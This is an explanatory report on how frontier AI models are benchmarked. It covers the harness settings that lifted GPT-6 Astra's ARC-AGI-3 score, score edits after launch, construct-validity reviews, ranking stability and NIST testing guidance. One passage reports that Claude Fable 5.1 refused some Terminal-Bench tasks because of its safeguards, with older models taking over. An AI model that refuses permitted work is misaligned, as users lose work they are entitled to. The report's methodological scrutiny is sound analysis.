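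When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, it added instructions to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary changes and aim for "clean, mergeable code". The instructions resemble those in Codex, and OpenAI says it didn't optimize them for the benchmark. They address the kinds of faults that METR's maintainers complained about. With the instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on FrontierCode's main set, against 53.5% for the older Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI doesn't give a score without the instructions, so their effect is unknown.

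Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes refuses a task, which is the main complication in interpreting its scores. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1, with extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity. Vals AI, a testing company, let two older Claude models take over after a refusal (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). With their help, Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The score falls to 79.03% if every task on which an older model helped counts as a failure.

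The older models had helped on 23 of the 267 tasks, and the six-point drop means that 16 of those were solved. The higher score is the better guide for a customer who uses the same arrangement. The lower score may understate Fable 5.1's own ability, because without the safeguards it might have solved some of those tasks itself. According to the news article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers had the same trouble with Claude Fable 5, which refused some prompts or passed them to an older model.

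Some small disagreements have no clear cause. Anthropic scores Claude Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026), while OpenAI's table lists 44.5%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of scientific work, Anthropic reports the higher score for the same model, 24.7% against OpenAI's 21.4%. The software company Vellum lists standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, so chance could easily explain the difference on that test.

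OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". In its own table, GPT-6 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE, but Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead on FrontierCode and Claude Opus 5 on the coding-agent index. Most of these leads are about a point or less. Claude Opus 5's 15-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is much stronger evidence of a real difference, at least on that kind of task.

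## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%

The same launch table listed GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that makes the benchmark, published two headline scores for the model, 99.9% and 62.7%. The scores came from harnesses that differed in how much the model could remember from one move to the next.

### Games without instructions

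*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the benchmark's technical report, divides its 135 games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for a competition.

A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and takes one action per turn, pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) reports that the public games have 183 levels. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols to test how quickly a player learns something new.

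ARC Prize measures this by counting actions, and thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. To set a baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to try the games, about ten people per game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished.

If the baseline is h actions and a model finishes the level in a actions, the technical report gives the level score as

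S = min(1.15, h / a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, h / a is 0.5 and the level score is 0.5², or 25%. With 14 actions, the model would score 51%. An unfinished level scores zero. With five actions, the model would reach the cap, and the formula as printed would give 1.15², or 132%. But the maximum is 115% in both the report's text and ARC Prize's documentation, so the cap presumably applies after the squaring.

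Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the model finishes the first k, the game score is

E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ).

In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. A model that matches the baseline on the first five levels and fails the last one gets 15/21, or 71%. If it takes twice the baseline number of actions on each of those five levels, it gets a quarter of that, about 18%. The first term in the formula stops a very fast model from scoring above 100%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

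ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one. But in the data released with ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and only two of the 14 people who tried one game finished it. The online commenter momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the baseline comes only from successful players and that the scoring then penalizes anyone slower. This matters when reading the scores, because a model can be well short of 100% and still do better than most people. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

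ARC Prize loosened the scoring slightly on April 14, 2026. The baseline had been the second-best player on each level, which could be unreasonably hard to match if that player had made one lucky early choice. The change hardly mattered for AI at that time, because the best model had scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March.

### The two settings that tripled a score

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

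Sol writes private reasoning before it replies. On each turn, ARC Prize's harness sent it the current grid and a record of earlier turns. In its reasoning, Sol might work out that a blue block moves whenever it touches a wall. It then replied with an action and perhaps a short note. The harness kept the action and the note but deleted the reasoning, so on the next turn Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves. The first setting, retained reasoning, keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, so Sol can continue with a plan it made several moves earlier.

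With the second setting, compaction, OpenAI's software replaces a long history with a summary, and the model continues from that. Without it, the harness deleted the oldest messages when the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record can hold about 42 grids, and a single hard level can take 50 actions. Sol therefore lost its record of the early levels, which are meant to teach the rules.

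With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to start over. OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so it isn't clear how much each one helped. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result, but it compared the same model on the same 25 games, and a nearly threefold rise is hard to explain by luck.

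The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games, because Opus 5's score is from the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This is consistent with ARC Prize's technical report, which says the semi-private games are harder, but ARC Prize's later testing policy says the public games are harder.

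ARC Prize used such a bare harness because it had concluded that scores from a harness made for the benchmark mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who built it. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

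OpenAI's two settings are different, because any customer can use them for any task. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted this and said that general settings were fair even if they differed between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

### Astra's results with both harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, ARC Prize had tested it both ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games:

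| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

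ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once and not to average, so the 99.9% is the best of six Provider Adapter runs, which average 98.3%. It came at high effort rather than max, and the small differences among the six runs could easily be due to chance.

The strangest result is that Astra scored twice as high in the Standard column with no reasoning as with low effort. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is at most about eight points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 17.7 points. ARC Prize doesn't explain it. With reasoning switched off, Astra may have done its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it would have done some of that thinking in hidden reasoning, which the harness discards. The costs fit this explanation, since the run without reasoning was the most expensive of all, but nobody has tested it.

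In the bottom row, where effort is set to "none", there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, must account for most of the gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

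The Provider Adapter runs scored higher and also cost less. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, they used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. At max effort, they cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

### Why 99.9% and 7.8% don't belong together

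OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for Sol. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness and that the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Launch coverage in The Next Web (2026) repeated the comparison without this caveat, as the outlet later acknowledged.

OpenAI seems to have known roughly what Sol would have scored with the newer harness. A Hacker News commenter on launch day quoted a note from the post in which OpenAI estimated about 30%. That gives four numbers to compare:

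| | Standard harness | With OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's settings is almost 13 times Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness, but that ratio reflects the change in harness as well as the change in model. Astra still scores much higher than Sol when both models use the same setup, eight times as high with the Standard harness and a little over three times as high with OpenAI's settings.

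OpenAI's o3 scored lower on the older ARC-AGI-1, a set of static puzzles, after its release because, as with FrontierMath, customers received a different model from the one OpenAI first tested. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* reported in December 2024 that a preview of o3 solved 82.8% of 400 public puzzles for $6,677, and 91.5% with about 172 times as much computation. On the semi-private puzzles, the preview scored about 76% at the cheaper setting. The released o3 scored 53% at medium effort when ARC Prize tested it the following April. Astra's two scores, by contrast, come from one model, and a developer who turns on the same settings should be able to get the higher one.

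### Which harness to use

ARC Prize argues that a minimal shared interface allows consistent comparison of models from different companies. It says the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. It believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with that.

OpenAI argues that a test should match how people use the model. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in context, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions that are rare in practice.

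A shared interface isn't neutral if it suits one model's training better than another's, as happened to gpt-oss on the SWE-bench leaderboard. It also matches the human test poorly, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. But ARC Prize is right that results from each company's own software are harder to compare, because a model might lead only because its software summarizes old moves better. The 99.9% score is the better guide for a developer who builds on OpenAI's interface with the recommended settings. The 62.7% score is more useful to someone whose software doesn't retain reasoning, or who wants to know how well Astra can keep track of a long task using only its own notes.

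ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and promises to label them, but its *Results* page still mixes them, listing Astra at 99.95% and Sol at 7.78% in the same column without naming a harness. Later entries include 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models, at least under whichever harness produced those scores.

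### Not proof of general intelligence

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone, but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

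Its reason is that the test is narrow. The games have fixed rules, a small set of moves and a definite way to win, while real problems often have none of these. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. A model that can't learn simple games that people can learn is clearly missing something, but one that can learn them may still have other gaps. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching people's action counts doesn't show that a model formed the same ideas about a game or revised them in the same way.

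Training on similar games is another possible complication. A developer could generate thousands of them, and ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether by accident or on purpose. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colors, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. OpenAI says in a footnote that the harness settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, but the footnote doesn't cover the training data.

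### Numbers that changed after publication

OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed. Some have changed again since:

| Test and model | First version | Later that day | September 4 | Later version |
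|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better), Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better), Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so for a few hours its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 looked twice as large. But the edits also raised two Claude scores on a health benchmark, Fable 5.1's from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%.

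OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. The FrontierMath figures are consistent with a switch between runs or settings. Claude Fable 5.1's scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and then 36 correct answers out of 41.

The ARC-AGI-3 score had changed too. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6%, ARC Prize's result at max effort. The published 99.9% is the result at high effort. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, so it probably changed the figure to follow that rule.

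Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on recent browser vulnerabilities, is harder to interpret. OpenAI first told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy, which would make 5.5% the fairer number. But OpenAI later added a note to the table that supports 11.5% instead. It says that the 5.5% was an artifact of a 300-turn limit that customers wouldn't face, and that Sol got 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits.

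Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions until the scores improve, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is more than noise. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data and evaluation company, found late changes unsurprising because setups are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score. That would have settled most of these questions, since the archived copies show only that the scores changed.

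### The same 61 as its predecessor

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but in OpenAI's own table Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, below Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and slightly above Sol at 60.9.

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on separate tests. These include Humanity's Last Exam, the factual-knowledge test AA-Omniscience, and tests of office work, customer support, scientific programming and reading long documents. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights, so another firm could weight the same results differently and get a different ranking.

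Astra tied with Sol despite large differences in both directions on individual tests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a four-point rise in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, alongside the drop in hallucination rate from 92% to 51%. Astra also gained six points on Humanity's Last Exam and about 80 rating points on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. But it lost about 80 rating points on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, and two to three points each on tests of banking support, scientific programming and long documents.

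If accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 10% of the index at launch and the hallucination rate 5%, Astra's improvement on that test was worth 0.4 + 2.05, or about 2.5 points. Its index score rose by only 0.3 points, so the other tests together must have lowered it by about two points. A customer who mainly wants fewer false statements would notice a big improvement over Sol, while a bank using Astra to answer customers' questions might see a slight decline. Both would pay more, because Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol at max effort.

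None of the tests that Artificial Analysis describes in its Astra article involves learning an unfamiliar game, so the index and ARC-AGI-3 don't contradict each other. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of the index the next day, with harder tasks and more private test sets. Astra's 61 can't be compared with scores on that version.

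## What benchmark papers leave undefined, and the guidance written in response

ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns something new, so critics can check whether the games and the scoring fit that aim. Many benchmark papers define their construct too loosely for such a check. In a review published in November 2025, Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly all of the 445 papers they examined, each of which introduced a language-model benchmark.

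### The review of 445 papers

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini then removed papers that weren't about what models can do, reported no test results, or needed audio or video, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts checked these by hand and kept 445.

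One expert answered a set of questions about each paper, and a second person sorted the answers into categories. To test the coding, the team reviewed 46 papers twice. Agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time, so the results are approximate:

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
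|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Took at least some items from a convenience sample | 39.3% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

A convenience sample is a set of items that were easy to get, such as an existing exam. The 39.3% of papers that used convenience samples includes 12.3% that used only these samples and 27.0% that also chose items in other ways. The review's recommendations mention only the 27.0%, which understates how common the practice is.

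Of the papers that defined their construct, 47.8% chose one whose meaning researchers still disagree about, such as harmlessness. Many constructs also combine several abilities. An agent benchmark may require a model to understand a request, plan the work and produce output in the right format. A single score doesn't show which of these a model is bad at. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

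Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as an example. Its makers say it is useful for probing "informal reasoning ability" and that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would measure how much each problem depends on each skill. The problems also require arithmetic, so a model can reason correctly but get the answer wrong because of a multiplication error. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, but other testers might not. Bean and colleagues suggest letting every model answer with an expression such as "12 × 37", which the grading program would then work out.

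The reviewers approve of GSM8K's use of problems written from scratch and its comparison of models over several runs. But GSM8K has no secret set of problems and no analysis of the models' errors. Models later did noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests contamination. The reviewers conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for "grade school maths questions" but that a claim about logical reasoning needs more support.

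The review makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the construct.
2. Measure only that construct.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyze the models' errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

The review covers only leading conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist journals. It also ends in 2024, before ARC-AGI-3 and most of the other tests in the September 2026 launch tables. And it mostly records what papers report, so it can miss a faulty answer key behind a well-argued paper or make a sound benchmark look weak if the paper doesn't defend it.

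### Estimating validity from scores

Researchers can get some of the missing evidence by checking whether scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together. Kearns, who also worked on the review, looked for such patterns in the scores of 4,395 open models for an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

Psychologists often use a factor model for this purpose. It assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to the test:

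score = L₁f₁ + L₂f₂ + … + e.

Here f₁ and f₂ are a model's abilities, and the weights L₁ and L₂ measure how much the test depends on each. Larger language models do better at almost everything, so a factor model tends to find one ability behind all the scores, and that ability may be little more than size. An earlier study had called such a factor "artificial general ability".

Computer scientists more often use scaling laws, which predict scores from a model's size or the computation used to train it. A newer version, observational scaling laws, compresses a model's scores on several tests into a few numbers and uses those to predict its other scores. This method doesn't account for errors specific to one test, so one test's strict answer format can distort the estimate of a model's ability.

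Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

ability = w × log(size) + the part that size doesn't explain

adjusted score = weighted sum of abilities + error.

The adjustment allows for guessing and for scores flattening near their lowest and highest values. The model assumes that each ability rises with the logarithm of size, that all questions within a task are equally hard, and that five abilities are enough. Kearns chose five after comparing the scores with random data.

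The scores came from 19 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. The structured model beat the plain factor model on two measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity, but did slightly worse on the measures of fit alone.

The structured model also had no single dominant factor. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation in scores, whereas one factor accounted for 72% in the ordinary factor model. Kearns concludes that the general ability was a stand-in for size. But a factor model that used the adjusted scores and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the adjustment to the scores probably made most of the difference.

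Kearns then tested prediction by hiding one task at a time. Each method learned from the 80% of models with the lowest scores on that task and predicted the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone.

The structured model's lead over observational scaling laws is not statistically significant. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.64, from a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. A paired test is more suitable because both methods predicted the same 19 tasks, but on the published errors it still gives a p-value of about 0.18. About 70% of the lead comes from a single task, Temporal Sequences.

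The thesis usefully demonstrates a method, but it doesn't validate the benchmarks in current launch tables. It covers one family of multiple-choice tasks and only open models, from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025. Kearns also chose the descriptions of the abilities, such as simple counting or multi-step reasoning, after seeing which tasks grouped together.

Researchers also disagree about what a valid measure requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares three accounts. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by its relations to other constructs, which researchers can test with correlations. Messick looks at the evidence that links a score to its interpretation and use. A third account requires that the construct exists and causes the scores. Kearns's correlations fit the first account best. They can't satisfy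 the third because, as Kearns acknowledges, the data don't support causal claims.

### Can rankings be right when scores are wrong?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but points out that they have driven progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the institute's website, he argues that benchmarks have worked because rankings hold up much better than scores.

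His main evidence comes from ImageNet, the image-recognition test that dominated the field in the 2010s. A model's accuracy often changed on a different set of images, even a similar one, but models that did better on ImageNet usually did better elsewhere too. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web images, making it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

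Hardt says the stable model rankings seen in the ImageNet tests don't automatically carry over to language models. Every model in those tests learned from the same training images. Language models learn from different and often secret collections of text, so a weaker model can rank higher if its training included more material like the test.

When an index combines several tests into one ranking, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose an index averages ranks over three tests. Model A beats Model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join. They take the last two places on the first two tests but score between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B leads, although neither model's scores have changed. An index that averages scores,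 such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, avoids this problem.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested a remedy for unequal preparation in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on the same practice items for each benchmark. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

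| | Tau, models as released | Tau, after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

An average of 0.52 means two benchmarks disagree roughly a quarter of the time about which of two models is better. Giving the models equal training cuts this to about an eighth. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, which is strong evidence that differences in preparation cause much of the disagreement.

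The remedy has limited use for the models in launch tables. It requires access to each model for training and at least a thousand practice items per benchmark, and the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar gains with a method that doesn't need the practice items. Even then, the result ranks models by what they could do after extra training, while most customers use a model without it.

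For the best current models, the larger problem is that their scores are too close together. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of September 2026. The top ten entries were within 3.6 points of each other, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and formed three distinct groups.

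Errors in the tests add to the problem. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the typical entry's passing patches. Regrading the top 30 entries with those tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had different scores. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighboring entries is mostly noise. But regrading did pick out a leading group of five from 23 entries that had been statistically tied.

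Dong and colleagues argue that when models' scores are crowded together, grading more finely often works better than the usual response of making a harder benchmark. The contest scores on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, separate its top ten models into three groups. If each contest is instead graded pass or fail, with the median human's score as the pass mark, all ten tie. Raising the pass mark to the winner's score separates the top models again, but 89% of the older models then fail every contest.

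Finer grading works only if the task has a quantity to measure, such as speed. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 20% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 but in none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified problems they sampled. Finer grading could therefore help rank programs that optimize something, but using it for ordinary bug fixes would require a different kind of task.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, using several benchmarks and scoring methods. Here too, the middle-ranked models changed position the most, and one model adapted for finance spanned nine rank positions. Hardt's argument therefore holds best for models that are far apart, and a ranking is much less useful to a buyer choosing between close competitors.

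### Draft guidance for testers

NIST released draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, to encourage testers to follow consistent practices. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests frontier models, wrote the draft for technical staff at companies and independent testing groups.

NIST's draft covers the three stages of a test: setting an objective and choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. Disputes about model launches have arisen at all three stages, over issues such as a claim about expert reasoning and a missing harness description. But NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and it asked readers when other methods would be more useful.

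The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST doesn't seem to have issued a final version since. It said it had no plans to publish the feedback, so the comments that are public are mainly those that commenters released themselves.

Researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft focuses on what models can do and includes too little about how reliably they do it. They called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil rights groups praised the effort to improve validity and reproducibility and asked NIST to expand it.

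An international network of AI measurement bodies published its own best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), in July 2026. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, so it gives little help with construct validity. It also leaves out tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. For the extra problems agents raise, such as harness design, it refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2, which it still cites as a draft.

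NIST took a broader approach in a second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026). It describes a four-stage method for organizations to design tests around their own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and the "athlon" is a series of events that the AI system goes through, as in a decathlon. A bank could use the method to test an assistant on its customers' questions instead of relying on a general score.

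Such a test would probably predict the assistant's usefulness to that bank better than a public benchmark would. But its result would be hard to compare with another bank's, and outsiders couldn't reproduce it without the questions. Comments on AI 200-2 closed on October 6, 2026.

### Accuracy on these items and on all items like them

NIST went further on statistics in February 2026, when it published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all items of that kind.

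Suppose two models average 85% and 83% on GPQA Diamond over very many runs. The first is better on these questions, but the second could still have higher generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

For benchmark accuracy, NIST averages repeated runs on each item and counts only the randomness in the answers as uncertainty. For generalized accuracy, it recommends a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

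1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

A model of ability 2 has an 88% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The method is called "mixed" because it treats each model's ability as a fixed number and the item difficulties as random draws from a bell curve.

Suppose a benchmark has only three items, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 0. A model with an ability of 2 has a benchmark accuracy of about 90%, the average of its chances of answering each item correctly. If the difficulties of all possible items follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model's generalized accuracy is the average over that curve, about 84%. Testers don't know the curve and have to estimate it from the items, so generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error than benchmark accuracy. The mixed model can narrow that margin if its assumptions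 hold.

The method also shows differences that an average hides. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. A model tended to get the same table question right every time or wrong every time, but its answers to the same argument question varied more from run to run. For GPQA Diamond, the estimated difficulties correlated only weakly with the question writers' difficulty labels. People and models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be inaccurate.

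The calculation also depends on the items being a fair sample of some larger set. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks chose any of their items at random. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed, so its items resemble other questions chosen that way, not expert questions in general. A mixed model can estimate accuracy on "all items like these", but the benchmark's creators have to define that larger set.

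### Secret items and outside checks

In July 2026, NIST launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary testing program that keeps its test items secret. Data providers submit an original dataset and a task, and model providers submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, so developers can't train on the items.

AITE began with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bordoloi, 2026). NIST plans to expand AITE to hundreds of tests in four phases but hasn't set dates. For each score, the AITE leaderboard will list the dataset, task, model, metric and a measure of uncertainty, which is more than many launch tables provide.

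Keeping test problems private protects against contamination but makes errors harder to find, as happened with FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private. NIST's neutrality as a host doesn't prevent mistakes in a genomics answer key, and NIST's overview of AITE doesn't describe any outside review of the items.

A program like AITE could get some of both benefits by letting independent experts check the items under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing old items once it replaces them. Publishing a small sample from the start would also let outsiders judge the task, though they would still have to trust NIST and the data provider about the rest.

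## US scrutiny of frontier models: CAISI's tests and a classified cyber benchmark

CAISI, the NIST center that drafted the guidance on automated benchmarks, also tests models and publishes some of the results. Its best-known reports compare Chinese models with American ones, and US officials have used the scores to argue against relying on foreign AI. In June 2026, President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in a new kind of test, a classified benchmark of hacking ability whose results determine which models the government asks to see early.

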